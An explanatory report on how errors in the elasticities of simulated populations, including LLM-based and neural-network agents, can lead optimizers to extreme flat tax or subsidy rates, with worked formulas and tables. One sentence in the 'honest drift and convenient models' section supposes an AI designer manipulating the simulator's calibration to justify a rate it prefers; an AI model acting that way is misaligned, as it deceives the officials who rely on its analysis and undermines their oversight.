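# Can simple tax and subsidy rules still exploit errors in a model of human behavior?

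## What does it mean to exploit a model through a simple rule?

Before a government changes a tax or subsidy, officials usually test the change on a model of the people it will affect. For decades, that model has been a set of equations or a program that applies the tax code to survey data on households. Since about 2020, researchers have also simulated economies in which artificial agents work, earn and spend, and have used AI systems to search for the taxes that make those economies perform best. In this report, the designer is the official, optimization program or AI system that ultimately sets the policy.

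A policy can do very well among modeled people and badly among real ones if the two react to incentives differently. One proposed safeguard is to limit the designer to simple rules, such as a single tax rate for everybody. But the designer still uses the model to choose that rate.

### Elasticity, the flat tax and the linear subsidy

Economists measure how strongly people react to an incentive by an elasticity, which is the percentage change in a behavior when the incentive for it changes by one percent. For income taxes, the incentive is the share of each extra dollar that people keep, and the behavior is the taxable income they report, which depends on hours worked but also on deductions, avoidance and evasion. Suppose the tax rate on each extra dollar rises from 30 to 37 percent. People then keep 63 cents instead of 70, which is 10 percent less. With an elasticity of 0.4, taxable income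 falls by 0.4 × 10 = 4 percent, so someone who reported $50,000 now reports $48,000. With an elasticity of zero, they would still report $50,000.

Under certain assumptions, the elasticity of taxable income is all an economist needs to know about behavior to work out the best tax. *The Elasticity of Taxable Income with Respect to Marginal Tax Rates* (Saez, Slemrod and Giertz, 2012) sets out those assumptions and explains what else an economist has to estimate when those assumptions fail. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that the elasticity can itself change when tax rates change, and the best rate then changes too.

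A flat tax applies one rate, τ, to all income and returns the revenue to everyone in equal lump sums. With τ at 30 percent and an average income of $50,000, each person gets $15,000 back. Someone with no income is $15,000 better off, someone on $50,000 breaks even, and someone on $150,000 pays a net $30,000. This redistributes a good deal, even though everyone faces the same rate. It is the simplest form of a negative income tax, a scheme in which people below some income receive money from the tax system. Google DeepMind's *Economic Policy for AGI* puts a negative income tax at the center of its recommended strategy, after multiple AI agents evaluated 24 labor, welfare and tax measures.

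Similarly, a linear subsidy pays a fixed amount, s, for each unit of an activity, with no cap and no tiers. If a government pays $300 per solar panel, it pays the same for the hundredth panel as for the first. The elasticity here describes how much more of the activity people take up when the payment rises.

A policy class is the set of rules a designer may choose from. The class of flat taxes has one free number. *Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, 2026) describes taxes with two numbers, an overall level and a degree of progressivity. The planner in *LLM Economist* sets seven numbers, one for each income bracket. Researchers at the software company Salesforce developed the AI Economist, in which the planner is a neural network that sets a whole schedule of brackets for a population of learning agents.

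A designer also needs an aim, which can be expressed as a welfare weight, ḡ. This is the value placed on a dollar left with taxpayers relative to a dollar of public money, averaged in proportion to income. At ḡ = 0.5, a dollar left with taxpayers counts half as much as a dollar of revenue. At ḡ = 0, only revenue counts, so a designer of a flat tax wants the largest lump sum that the tax can pay for.

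### Simulated populations and their errors

The simulated population is the set of modeled people on whom the designer tests a policy before using it. The most established kind of simulation is tax-benefit microsimulation, which uses household records to calculate what each household would pay and receive under new rules. The Nuffield Foundation's *Advancing evidence-based policy with AI & tax-benefit microsimulation* describes one such tool, PolicyEngine, which is used by people within the UK government and by think tanks across the political spectrum. The simplest microsimulations hold behavior fixed, which amounts to assuming an elasticity of zero.

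Other simulated populations make their own decisions. Karten and colleagues gave 100 copies of a large language model (LLM) the biographies of imaginary American workers, with earning power drawn from census data. Each worker chose their weekly hours, the planner adjusted the tax brackets, and the workers adapted before the planner changed the brackets again. Mi and colleagues instead trained neural networks to imitate households in the US Consumer Expenditure Survey. An LLM then proposed tax policies, tested each in the simulated economy and picked one. Both are research projects. Official uses of simulated people have so far been more modest. GovTech Singapore's *Before It Goes Public* describes AI personas that help officials find blind spots in government messages before citizens see them.

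A simulated population can give wrong answers because of sampling noise or misspecification. Sampling noise is the variation between runs, so the average answer of 20 simulated workers to a question about a tax change will vary more than the average of 2,000. Misspecification is an error in the model itself that more data of the same kind would not remove. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, separated the two on survey-style questions about party preference, immigration, religion and a company scandal. They compared simulated answers with human ones as they added simulated people. The gap shrank at first, then levelled off at around 50 to 100 people, well above zero. When they drew growing samples of real human answers instead, the gap kept falling towards zero. Simulating more people would therefore have made the average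 answer more stable but left the remaining error in place.

A misspecified model can still fit well on average. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a case where simulated answers run slightly too high for one group and slightly too low for another. The errors average to zero overall, but the estimated difference between the groups is off by the full gap between the two errors, however large the sample. The same is true if one group faces a low tax and the other a high one. In the example above, income really falls by 4 percent when the rate goes from 30 to 37. Suppose the simulated incomes are 1 percent too high at the lower rate and 1 percent too low at the higher. Average income looks right, but the simulated fall is about 6 percent, so the designer infers an elasticity of 0.6 instead of 0.4.

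*Economic World Model* illustrates the difference between fitting levels and fitting responses. The model's simulated distribution of household consumption overlaps the observed one by 94.9 percent. But an elasticity describes a change, and the model predicted changes in hours worked for 2020–2024 only slightly better than assigning every household the average change. It scored 0.94 on a scale where that assumption scores 1 and perfect prediction scores 0. It scored a much better 0.52 for the level of hours, but much of that accuracy comes from starting with each household's observed hours.

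More observations of the same kind may not help, because they come from life under the old policy. The economist Robert Lucas pointed out in 1976 that people adapt to a new policy, so a relationship estimated under the old one can break down. Idiosyncratic errors, which differ between groups, partly cancel when the designer adds the groups up, but an error shared by the whole simulated population does not. *Wrong Together* (2026), a study of simulated survey respondents, warns that all the models may have the same error, so agreement among simulators does not rule out a shared error.

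### When the model puts rates in the wrong order

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI planning, defines a model as exploitable if one policy is strictly better than another in the model but strictly worse in reality. Optimizing in such a model can do harm, because switching to the policy that looks better can make the real outcome worse.

A flat tax is enough to produce such a reversal. Suppose the rate is 60 percent, average income is $50,000, and the designer cares only about revenue, which is $30,000 per person. Raising the rate to 70 percent would leave people with 30 cents of each extra dollar instead of 40, a fall of 25 percent. The simulated population has an elasticity of 0.2, so its average income drops by 5 percent to $47,500 and revenue rises to $33,250 per person. Real people have an elasticity of 0.8, so their average income drops by 20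 percent to $40,000 and revenue falls to $28,000. The designer loses $2,000 per person instead of gaining the predicted $3,250. The model matched the real economy exactly at the old rate, so no check against current data would have revealed the error.

This definition depends only on how the model ranks the policies. A model that overstated revenue by $3,000 at every rate would be inaccurate, but it would still lead the designer to the right rate. A reversal in the ranking may also be harmless, for example if it involves two rates so bad that no designer would choose either. Regret measures the damage as how much worse the chosen policy does in reality than the best policy in the same class. If 60 and 70 percent were the only options, the regret in the example would be $2,000 per person. Because regret compares only policies within the class, it leaves out the loss from using a flat tax at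 all. The best possible flat tax has zero regret but may still do considerably worse than a well-designed schedule of brackets.

### Honest drift and convenient models

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* notes that the danger of a poor approximation comes from both adversaries and the optimizer itself. In tax policy, these are different situations, but people can easily describe them in the same words.

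In the first, which could be called honest drift, the designer pursues the intended goal and searches for the rate that scores best. Each score reflects both the rate's real merit and the model's error about it, so the search favors rates whose merit the model overestimates, even if nobody intends this. When Mi and colleagues told their LLM planner to raise GDP, it generally chose lower and less progressive income taxes than the same LLM did without the simulator. As a result, by 2025 simulated hours were 13.29 percent higher and simulated GDP was 8.89 percent higher. The extra GDP came mainly from the extra hours, and the household model predicts changes in hours poorly. This doesn't show that the planner drifted into an error. Mi and colleagues say that such counterfactuals have no observed ground truth, so the simulation alone can't establish whether real households would have worked that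 much more.

With a convenient model, the designer instead starts with a preferred rate and looks for a model that recommends it. An official who favors a 70 percent rate can adopt a study with a low elasticity, and an opponent can adopt one with a high elasticity. Neither has to invent an estimate, because published estimates vary with the sample and the method. An AI system with its own reason to prefer a rate could do the same if it could influence how the simulator was calibrated.

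Honest drift and the choice of a convenient model can lead to the same rate, supported by the same projections, but they call for different defenses. In honest drift, the designer searches over policies with the model fixed, so a smaller policy class at least narrows the search. It doesn't help when the designer has already settled on a policy and is searching for a model that justifies it. The distinction is blurry in practice. An analyst who tries several elasticities in good faith and stops when the answer looks sensible has done a little of both.

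### Why people propose simple rules

The case for simplicity is partly political. Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2021), in *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, extended the AI Economist to pandemic policy and argued that a real-world policy should be simple enough for people to accept. They used log-linear rules, whose weights show how the policy responds to each input, such as the vaccination rate. *Balancing Profit and Fairness in Risk-Based Pricing Markets* (2025), which trains an AI regulator for firms that set prices by consumer group, likewise calls interpretability critical to the wider adoption of AI-generated policy. A legislature can debate a flat tax rate of 40 percent and an outside economist can check the calculation, but neither is easy when a neural network sets a schedule of tax brackets.

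There is also a technical argument for simple policies. Trott and colleagues suggest that they may be more robust, meaning that they would hold up better when the simulation differs from the world. The reasoning is the same as in warnings about overfitting in statistics. If a quirk of the simulator makes workers in one bracket ignore taxes, a planner with seven rates can tax that bracket heavily, while a planner with one rate can't single it out. The reasoning is weaker for an error that every simulated worker shares, because a planner can exploit that error with a single rate.

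### Two meanings of "extreme"

People who worry about a badly tuned policy often say it will be extreme, which can mean either that a rate is far from the true optimum or that it merely looks unusual. In the example, a rate of 70 percent was too high because real people responded strongly. If their elasticity had been the model's 0.2, the move to 70 percent would have raised $3,250 per person, as predicted, and a cautious designer who stayed at 60 percent would have been further from the best rate.

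What looks unusual also depends on the period. In the mid-twentieth century the top income tax rates in the United States and Britain were above 90 percent, and the American top rate was still 70 percent in the late 1970s. Few people today would find a flat rate of 35 percent odd, but it could be much too high or much too low. Similarly, a subsidy of zero attracts no attention, even where a large one would have been worth the money.

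Simple rules could therefore help in two ways. They could limit harm, if a designer who sets a single number ends up with less regret than one who sets many when the model's elasticity is wrong. They could also reveal harm, if publishing a single number makes it more likely that somebody notices the mistake. A flat tax might fail to limit harm and still do well on visibility, if the rate is badly wrong but every voter knows what it is. It might also fail on both, because voters would see the 70 percent rate and not the mistaken elasticity of 0.2 behind it.

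## How does a wrong elasticity turn into an extreme tax or subsidy rate?

At the best flat tax rate, a small increase would raise exactly as much revenue as it loses by changing people's behavior. The gain depends mostly on current incomes, which a tax office can observe, but the loss depends on the elasticity, which the designer has to take from a model.

### Deriving the best flat tax

Suppose the flat tax is 30 percent, average income is $50,000 and the elasticity is 0.5. The government considers a rate of 31 percent. If nobody changed their behavior, the extra point would raise $500 per person. But people would keep 69 cents of each extra dollar instead of 70, which is 1.43 percent less, so their income would fall by 0.71 percent, or $357. The government would lose 30 percent of that, or $107. It would still gain $393 per person, so a designer who cares only about revenue should raise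 the rate.

*Designing, not Checking, for Policy Robustness* (Lockwood, Sial and Weinzierl, 2020) calls these two parts the mechanical and behavioral effects. The mechanical effect is smaller for a designer who also values money left with taxpayers. At ḡ = 0.5, taking $500 from them does $250 worth of harm, so the mechanical gain is only $250. The designer doesn't need to subtract anything else for the work people give up, because they had already chosen their hours so that the last one was barely worth working, and losing it leaves them almost no worse off.

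As the rate climbs, the behavioral loss grows for two reasons. One more point takes a larger share of what people still keep, and the government loses more tax on every dollar they stop earning. With average income Z and a small rate increase dτ, the gain and the loss are equal when

(1 − ḡ) × Z × dτ = τ × e × Z × dτ / (1 − τ).

Z and dτ cancel, which leaves

τ / (1 − τ) = (1 − ḡ) / e, or equivalently τ = (1 − ḡ) / (1 − ḡ + e).

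If only revenue counts, ḡ is zero and the best rate is 1/(1 + e). Piketty and Saez (2012), in *Optimal Labor Income Taxation*, derive both results and show that they hold whether people respond by working fewer hours, leaving work altogether or, over decades, getting less education. They also hold if luck partly determines earnings. Because e is the elasticity of total income, high earners count for more in it. If a tenth of the population earns a third of all income, an error in that group's elasticity gets a third of the weight.

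### Why low elasticities are the dangerous region

The left side of the formula, τ/(1 − τ), compares what the government takes from an extra dollar with what the earner keeps. For a designer who wants revenue, this ratio equals 1/e. If the elasticity is 0.5, the government should take two dollars for every dollar the earner keeps, a rate of 67 percent. If it is 0.1, the government should take ten dollars for every dollar kept, a rate of 91 percent. A similar rule for taxes on goods, which dates to the economist Frank Ramsey in 1927, sets higher taxes on goods whose buyers respond less. *An Inverse-Ramsey Tax Rule* (Micheletto, Moore and colleagues, 2025) shows that the appeal of Ramsey's rule can be reversed when overconfident taxpayers choose the tax system or strongly influence it.

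The derivative of the best rate gives its sensitivity to the elasticity:

dτ/de = −(1 − ḡ) / (1 − ḡ + e)².

The flat tax rate that raises the most revenue is 1/(1 + e), where e is the elasticity, so an error of a given size changes the rate most when e is small. Lowering e from 1.1 to 1 raises the rate from 48 to 50 percent, while lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the rate from 83 to 91 percent. The simplest microsimulations assume an elasticity of zero, so a program that searched one of them for the flat tax with the most revenue would choose a rate of 100 percent.

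A small error in the data can have a large effect too. Usher (2013), in *Two Sources of Bias in Estimating the Peak of the Laffer Curve*, gives an example in which economists estimate the elasticity by comparing two similar groups. One group's tax rate rises from 40 to 44 percent and its income grows by 9 percent, while the other group's rate stays the same and its income grows by 12 percent. Dividing the 3-point difference in growth by the 6.7 percent fall in the share of income the first group keeps gives an elasticity of 0.45 and a revenue-maximizing tax rate of 69 percent. If the first group's income had grown by 10 percent instead, the elasticity would be 0.3 and the rate 77 percent. The estimated rate therefore changes by eight percentage points because of a one-point difference in growth, which could easily come from something other than the tax.

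A wrong elasticity can produce an extreme rate even when the designer has moderate aims. Piketty and Saez show that a voter with the median income prefers the rate that the formula gives when ḡ equals the median income divided by the average, which is about 0.7 in the United States. This voter would choose 38 percent with an elasticity of 0.5 and 75 percent with an elasticity of 0.1. That is a gap of 37 points, compared with 24 for a designer who wants only revenue. At an elasticity of zero, the formula gives 100 percent for any ḡ below one, because the tax then redistributes income without shrinking it, so a moderate designer's rate has further to rise because it starts lower.

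The pattern also appears in a more detailed model. In *On the Specification of Models of Optimum Income Taxation* (1976), Nicholas Stern simulated people of different skill who chose between leisure and goods. He varied the elasticity of substitution between the two, which is related to the elasticity of taxable income but isn't the same number. With a moderate preference for equality and taxes used only to redistribute, the best flat rate was 75 percent at an elasticity of 0.1, 63 percent at 0.2, 43 percent at 0.5 and 31 percent at 0.9. Stern also proved that the best rate at an elasticity of zero is 100 percent, even if the government can choose any schedule of rates.

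Stern's paper was a response to an elasticity that James Mirrlees had assumed a few years earlier. Mirrlees, who founded the modern theory of optimal income taxation, had been surprised to find that the best rates were low, around 20 percent for the typical person. He had used a convenient formula for people's preferences that fixed the elasticity of substitution at 1. Stern estimated 0.4 from studies of labor supply and, in a central case where the government also had to pay for public spending, found a best rate of 54 percent. With an elasticity of almost 1 and everything else the same, the best rate would have been 35 percent.

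### Two models that agree at 30 percent

Suppose now that a designer who wants revenue has a simulated population that matches the current economy exactly. The tax rate is 30 percent, average income is $50,000 and revenue is $15,000 per person. Real people have an elasticity of 0.5, but the simulated ones have an elasticity of 0.1. If each elasticity stays the same at every tax rate, then revenue as a share of today's income is

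τ × ((1 − τ) / 0.7)^e.

At 30 percent, the term in brackets equals 1 and the elasticity has no effect, so both models give 0.30. If the rate rose by one percentage point, income would fall by 0.7 percent in reality and by 0.1 percent in the simulation, a difference small enough that a year's ordinary growth could hide it.

The best rate for the real population is 67 percent, which would raise $23,000 per person. In the simulation, the best rate is 91 percent, which raises $37,100. When the government adopts that rate, average income falls from $50,000 to $18,000 and revenue is $16,400 per person. The regret, or shortfall from what 67 percent would have raised, is $6,600 per person. Revenue is still higher than it was at 30 percent, so a designer who only checks whether revenue has gone up will think the policy worked.

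The table shows what happens for other simulated elasticities when the real one is 0.5.

| Simulated elasticity | Chosen rate | Predicted revenue per person | Actual revenue per person | Loss compared with the best rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 53% | $18,500 | $21,600 | 6% |
| 0.7 | 59% | $20,300 | $22,600 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 67% | $23,000 | $23,000 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 77% | $27,600 | $22,100 | 4% |
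| 0.2 | 83% | $31,300 | $20,300 | 12% |
| 0.1 | 91% | $37,100 | $16,400 | 29% |
| 0 | 100% | $50,000 | $0 | 100% |

An error of 0.2 in the simulated elasticity, in either direction, loses only 2 to 4 percent of the attainable revenue, because the revenue curve is nearly flat around its peak. The losses grow quickly as the simulated elasticity approaches zero. The starting tax rate of 30 percent doesn't affect these percentages, because it cancels out of the comparison.

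The model in this example is exploitable only over part of the range of tax rates. Below 67 percent, simulated and real revenue both rise with the rate, so the model ranks any two rates correctly. Between 67 and 91 percent, simulated revenue keeps rising while real revenue falls, so the model ranks any two rates in the wrong order. An optimizer that raises the rate until simulated revenue peaks at 91 percent will pass through this whole range.

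The example also assumes that the elasticity is the same at a tax rate of 91 percent as at 30 percent, and Usher shows how far off the formula can be when it isn't. In Usher's model, people hide part of their income from the tax office, and each additional dollar costs more to hide. In one case, an economist who measured the elasticity at a tax rate of 25 percent would get about 0.4 and calculate that revenue peaks at a rate of 71 percent, even though it keeps rising until the rate reaches 100 percent. If hiding income is cheap enough, the formula instead gives too high a rate. A simulated population could therefore have exactly the right elasticity at today's tax rate and still lead the designer to the wrong rate.

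Piketty and Saez suggest a more modest use of the formula: checking whether the current rate is above or below the formula's value at today's elasticity and welfare weight. This shows which way to move the rate without requiring any knowledge of distant rates. In the worked example, the true and simulated elasticities both imply an increase from 30 percent, but the simulated one gets the size of the increase wrong.

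### Which error costs more?

In the table, underestimating the elasticity by 0.4 loses 29 percent of attainable revenue, while overestimating it by 0.4 loses 6 percent. One reason is that the underestimate moves the rate further, by 24 points instead of 14. The other is that setting the rate too high loses more revenue than setting it too low by the same amount. When the true elasticity is 0.5, a rate 20 points above the best one loses 18 percent of attainable revenue, and a rate 20 points below loses 11 percent. The revenue curve is steeper above the peak because revenue has to fall from its maximum at a 67 percent rate to zero at 100 percent.

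Stern found the same asymmetry when the aim was social welfare instead of revenue. In the central case, the best tax rate was 54 percent, and a rate of 30 percent reduced welfare by as much as losing 2 percent of consumption would. The equivalent loss was 5 percent at a rate of 80 percent, which is about as far from the best rate, and 14 percent at a rate of 90 percent. Stern thought this asymmetry might justify a lower rate when the elasticity is uncertain. However, Stern's *How Should Ignorance of Response to Incentives Affect Tax Rates?* (1990) gives an example where uncertainty makes no difference, and in simulations by Lockwood and colleagues it generally raises the rate.

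The asymmetry is weaker if modelers tend to be wrong by a factor instead of by a fixed amount. If the true elasticity is 0.5, an estimate of 0.25, half the true value, gives a rate of 80 percent and loses 7 percent of attainable revenue. An estimate of 1, double the true value, gives a rate of 50 percent and loses 8 percent. The two errors are largely symmetric because, in the formula, the ratio of what the government takes to what the earner keeps is inversely proportional to the elasticity.

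If the two elasticities are swapped, so that real people have an elasticity of 0.1 and simulated people 0.5, the designer chooses a rate of 67 percent when 91 percent would have been best. This loses 16.5 percent of attainable revenue, compared with 29 percent in the original example. The dollar losses are close, at $6,100 per person with the swap and $6,600 without it, but the effects on income differ much more. A rate that is too high leaves average income $16,500 lower than it would be at the best rate, while one that is too low leaves it $5,700 higher. When the rate is too low, people keep the missing revenue, but when it is too high, much of the revenue is missing because people earn less.

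### Subsidies that pay for a known benefit

Underestimating people's response can also lead a designer to pay too much in subsidies, depending on what the subsidy is for.

Suppose each solar panel brings a benefit, b, of $100 to people other than its buyer, for example through cleaner air. Suppose also that each dollar of public money costs society $1.30, because taxes discourage work, so the cost of public funds, λ, is 1.3. Finally, suppose the number of panels is proportional to exp(ηs), where s is the subsidy in dollars and η is the proportional increase in uptake for each extra dollar. At η = 0.005, one more dollar increases uptake by about 0.5 percent.

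The best subsidy can again be found by considering a small change. If the government raises the payment by one dollar, everyone who would have bought a panel anyway gets a dollar that cost society $1.30, a net loss of λ − 1 per panel. The extra dollar also attracts new buyers, in proportion to η. Each new panel brings a benefit of b and costs λs in public funds. The new buyers themselves gain almost nothing, because they were on the verge of not buying. At the best subsidy, the gain and the loss are equal:

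η × (b − λs) = λ − 1, which gives s = b/λ − (λ − 1)/(λη).

The best subsidy is $31 when η = 0.005. At that level, raising it by another dollar for 1,000 buyers would cost society $300, which equals the total net benefit of the five extra panels, at $60 each. The best subsidy is $65 when η = 0.02.

Overestimating how strongly people respond makes this kind of subsidy too high. When people respond more, the subsidy leads to more new panels for each dollar that goes to people who would have bought one anyway. However strongly the simulated buyers respond, the subsidy can't exceed b/λ, which here is $77, because beyond that point even a new panel costs more than it is worth. An error in b or λ can still push the subsidy above this limit. The formula gives a subsidy of zero once η falls to 0.003.

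A subsidy that is too small can waste more than one that is too large, even though it looks more prudent and the error is less conspicuous. Suppose the simulated response is 0.02 and the real one is 0.005. The designer pays a subsidy of $65 instead of $31 and loses about $2 for every panel that people would have bought without a subsidy, when a gain of about $3 was possible. If the simulated response is 0.005 and the real one is 0.02, the designer pays $31 instead of $65 and gains about $54 out of a possible $90. That shortfall of about $36 is roughly seven times the $5 wasted by the oversized subsidy.

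The elasticity matters here only because λ is greater than 1. Jacobs and de Mooij (2015) argue in *Pigou meets Mirrlees* that tax distortions are irrelevant to the best tax on pollution. If the same holds for subsidies, the designer should set λ to 1. The second term then disappears, and the best subsidy is $100 no matter how strongly buyers respond.

### Subsidies that aim at a target

Governments often choose a quantity first and then look for the subsidy that will achieve it. In *The Impact of Demand Uncertainty on Consumer Subsidies for Green Technology Adoption*, Cohen, Lobel and Perakis (2016) model a government that wants the cheapest subsidy that will reach its target. Their examples of targets include President Obama's goal of a million electric vehicles on American roads by 2015 and California's plan to install about 1,940 megawatts of solar capacity.

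When a designer sets a subsidy to reach an uptake target, underestimating the response makes the subsidy too high. Doubling uptake requires exp(ηs) = 2, so s = ln 2/η. If the simulated response, η, is 0.005, the subsidy is $139. If the real response is 0.02, $35 would have been enough, and a $139 subsidy multiplies uptake by 16. For a program that starts with 1,000 panels, the designer expects to subsidize 2,000 panels for $277,000. The government instead subsidizes 16,000 panels for $2.2 million, when it could have reached its target for $69,000.

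In this case, halving the simulated response doubles the subsidy, and as the response approaches zero, the subsidy grows without limit. The formula contains neither b nor λ, so it doesn't compare the cost of a panel with its benefit. If a panel is worth $100 to others, as before, then each new panel at a subsidy of $139 costs society $180 in public funds. Overestimating the response is a much milder error. A designer who believes the response is 0.02 when it is really 0.005 sets a subsidy of $35 and increases uptake by 19 percent instead of doubling it.

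Other errors can make a targeted subsidy too low. Cohen and colleagues consider a government that knows the average demand for a product but ignores how uncertain that demand is. The manufacturer takes the uncertainty into account because it has to decide how many units to make before it knows how many people will want one. If demand is high, some buyers can't get one. The government therefore sets the subsidy too low and misses its target, in some cases by a wide margin. They demonstrate this with the Chevy Volt, a plug-in car with a list price of $39,145, for which American buyers could claim a $7,500 tax credit.

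A revenue target also changes the direction of the error for a flat tax. Suppose the government in the earlier example wants to raise exactly $22,500 per person at the lowest possible rate. Using its simulated elasticity of 0.1, it chooses 46 percent. Real people respond more strongly, so it collects only about $20,250. Reaching the target would have required a rate of 58 percent. The chosen rate is therefore 12 points too low, whereas the same wrong elasticity made the rate 24 points too high when the government wanted to maximize revenue.

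## How wrong can the elasticities of a simulated population be?

The elasticity of a simulated population can come from studies of real taxpayers, a designer's assumptions about what workers want, or what a language model learned in training. In the earlier example, underestimating the elasticity by 0.4 cost 29 percent of the revenue that the best flat tax could raise. Economists' estimates for real taxpayers differ by more than 0.4, and simulations add further errors.

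### How much economists disagree

Lockwood and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with three examples. Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez call 0.57 a "conservative upper bound" and would consider 0.9 extremely high. Seth Giertz has estimated values from 0.78 to 1.46. Charles Jones, whose model includes the effect of taxes on people who come up with new ideas, prefers assumptions that imply values as high as 2.36. Lockwood and colleagues inferred that number from the top tax rates Jones calculated.

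The table shows the flat tax rate that would raise the most revenue at each elasticity. Some of the elasticities come from studies of top earners, so the rates only illustrate how much they vary with the estimate used.

| Source of the elasticity | Elasticity | Flat tax that raises the most revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Range that Lockwood and colleagues treat as central | 0.30 to 0.50 | 77% to 67% |
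| Diamond and Saez, upper bound | 0.57 | 64% |
| Giertz, over three to six years | 0.78 to 1.46 | 56% to 41% |
| Jones, highest implied value | 2.36 | 30% |

The estimates also cover short periods. Most studies follow taxpayers for one to five years, but a government may keep a tax rate for decades, and people need years to change careers or get more education. Over longer periods, technology, schooling and social norms also change incomes, and economists can't easily separate those changes from the effect of the tax. In their review, Saez, Slemrod and Giertz concluded that there are no convincing estimates of the long-run elasticity.

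Lockwood and colleagues therefore asked nine prominent public finance economists to estimate the elasticity over at least 30 years, using the example of a seven-percentage-point rise in every federal income tax rate in the United States. Each economist divided a total probability of 1 among six ranges of values. This format shows how unsure each economist is as well as how much they disagree, because two economists with the same best guess may give different probabilities to a very low value. Nine people are too few to represent the profession, and Lockwood and colleagues describe the survey as a pilot. A designer can use this kind of survey to learn how unsure the experts are, but not whether they are all wrong in the same direction.

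### Why the estimates differ

People can respond to a tax in ways that a study of working hours would miss. In *Income Taxes, Gross Hourly Wages, and the Anatomy of Behavioral Responses*, Sumiya and Bagger (2025) used a 1987 Danish tax reform to separate these responses. The reform changed which income counted towards the middle tax bracket and let a married man use his wife's unused tax-free allowance for that bracket. Some husbands in the bottom bracket stayed there because their wives earned little. Others with similar incomes but higher-earning wives moved up to the middle bracket. At the average 1987 rates, the first group kept 49 percent of each extra krone and the second kept 43 percent. Sumiya and Bagger compared the two groups' pay until 1993.

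Among low-income husbands, the elasticity of annual earnings was 0.5. The elasticity of hours was only 0.1 and statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the elasticity of hourly wages was 0.4. The wage gap opened gradually. Men who faced the higher rate were less likely to be promoted to skilled or white-collar jobs or to move to a better job elsewhere. Among medium-income husbands, the effect on wages was smaller and not statistically significant.

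A simulation that gives every worker a fixed wage and lets only hours vary would leave out most of this response. It could reproduce the Danish hours perfectly and still have an elasticity of 0.1 instead of 0.5. A designer who relied on the 0.1 to maximize revenue would set a flat tax of 91 percent, while the best rate at 0.5 is 67 percent. Low-income husbands earn only a small part of a country's income, so the example exaggerates the error for Denmark as a whole. But the omission is common in simulations. In the one by Karten and colleagues, for example, workers choose their hours but never improve their skills.

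Economists who study hours can also underestimate elasticities if they ignore investment in skills. A standard method is to measure how much more people work as their wages rise over a career. Suppose a 25-year-old earns $20 an hour and each hour also gives experience worth $15 in future pay, while a 50-year-old earns $35 an hour and gains no useful experience. An hour of work is worth $35 to both, so they may work the same hours even if both would respond strongly to a change in that value. An economist who looks only at wages would see a 75 percent higher wage with no extra work and infer an elasticity of zero. Michael Keane and Richard Rogerson made this argument in a 2012 review of labor supply research. The elasticity here measures how people shift work between periods of their lives. It differs from the elasticity of taxable income, but a simulation of whole careers needs both.

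A change in pay can also have little effect because people don't notice it. Adamo and Cantarella (2026), in *Work that Counts, and Work that Doesn't*, compared how the same people responded to pay changes in an experiment and in their ordinary work. They recruited 1,632 people in Great Britain who earn money from online studies. In the experiment, participants searched grids for particular emojis. The pay per grid changed between rounds, the grids grew larger within each round, and participants decided when to skip to the next one. For ordinary work, Adamo and Cantarella compared each person's pay in a recent week with the pay they had expected, and checked the reported earnings against the platform's records.

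People responded to expected changes in pay about as strongly in their ordinary work as in the experiment, but responded much less to unexpected ones. The difference disappeared among people who could accurately recall what they had earned. The evidence from ordinary work is weaker than the experiment because nobody assigned the pay changes at random. Neither part of the study involved taxes.

Simulated workers are usually more like the participants in the experiment, who could see their pay throughout. In Karten and colleagues' simulation, each prompt tells the worker the current tax rate and their income after tax. Such a simulation could have the right elasticity for people who know their tax rate but still overstate the response of a real population in which many people don't know theirs.

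The law also partly determines the elasticity. Joel Slemrod and Wojciech Kopczuk argued in 2002 that governments in effect choose it when they decide which income to tax and how strictly to enforce the rules. Suppose the tax rate rises from 30 to 37 percent, so that people keep 10 percent less of each extra dollar they earn. Someone with an income of $50,000 responds by earning $500 less and moving $1,500 into tax-deductible spending. Taxable income falls by $2,000, or 4 percent, so the elasticity is 0.4. If the government had abolished the deduction first, taxable income would have fallen by only $500 and the elasticity would have been 0.1. The person's willingness to work is the same in both cases. A designer who calibrates a simulation to tax records from before the deduction was abolished would still use 0.4.

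### Elasticities that designers choose without measuring them

Simulated workers often have an elasticity that follows directly from the formula for their preferences. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) first tested its system on 100 simulated workers who chose only how many hours to work. Each worker's utility was their income after tax minus a penalty proportional to hours worked raised to the power of 3.5. The penalty for one more hour is then proportional to hours raised to the power of 2.5. A worker stops when that penalty equals the hour's pay after tax, so if the share of pay they keep rises by 1 percent, they work 1/2.5 = 0.4 percent more.

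The elasticity of these workers is therefore 0.4. They learned how much to work by trial and error, but the exponent determined what they would learn. An exponent of 2 would have given an elasticity of 1, and an exponent of 11 would have given 0.1. The choice of exponent matters little for this test, which was meant to check whether an AI system can find the best tax for a known population, but it would matter a great deal if a government used the resulting tax rate.

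The workers in Karten and colleagues' simulation are language models. In one version, they maximize a fixed utility formula, and their prompts indicate when a change in hours has made them worse off and which way to adjust. As a result, their response to taxes depends more on the formula than on what the language model has learned about people.

In another version, workers also lose utility when they are dissatisfied with their taxes, and the language model judges whether they are. One entrepreneur with an income of about $180,000 wants to keep at least 65 cents of each extra dollar. At a tax rate of 32 percent, the entrepreneur keeps 68 cents and is satisfied. By the same reasoning, the entrepreneur would still be satisfied at 34 percent but not at 36 percent. Karten and colleagues set the penalty for dissatisfaction so that a tax schedule that is wrong by one bracket halves utility. A response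 that jumps like this doesn't have a single elasticity, and an estimate from small tax changes could miss the jump.

### When the measured elasticity is 0.87 and the best one is 3

Zheng and colleagues also built a more complicated economy without specifying the elasticity in advance. Four agents move around a map, collect wood and stone, trade them and build houses, and some earn more coins per house than others. The most skilled agent learns to buy materials and build, while the others mostly collect materials and sell them. Zheng and colleagues adjusted the skills and the costs of work so that the income distribution roughly matched the 2018 US distribution. Like the match to consumption data in *Economic World Model*, this is a match of levels, and it doesn't ensure that the agents respond to taxes as Americans do.

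Zheng and colleagues measured the elasticity by training the agents under a range of flat taxes and recording the total income at each rate. A regression of income on the share that agents kept gave an elasticity of about 0.87. An economist working in the simulation could set any tax rate, observe every income exactly and hold everything else constant, which is close to ideal for measuring an elasticity.

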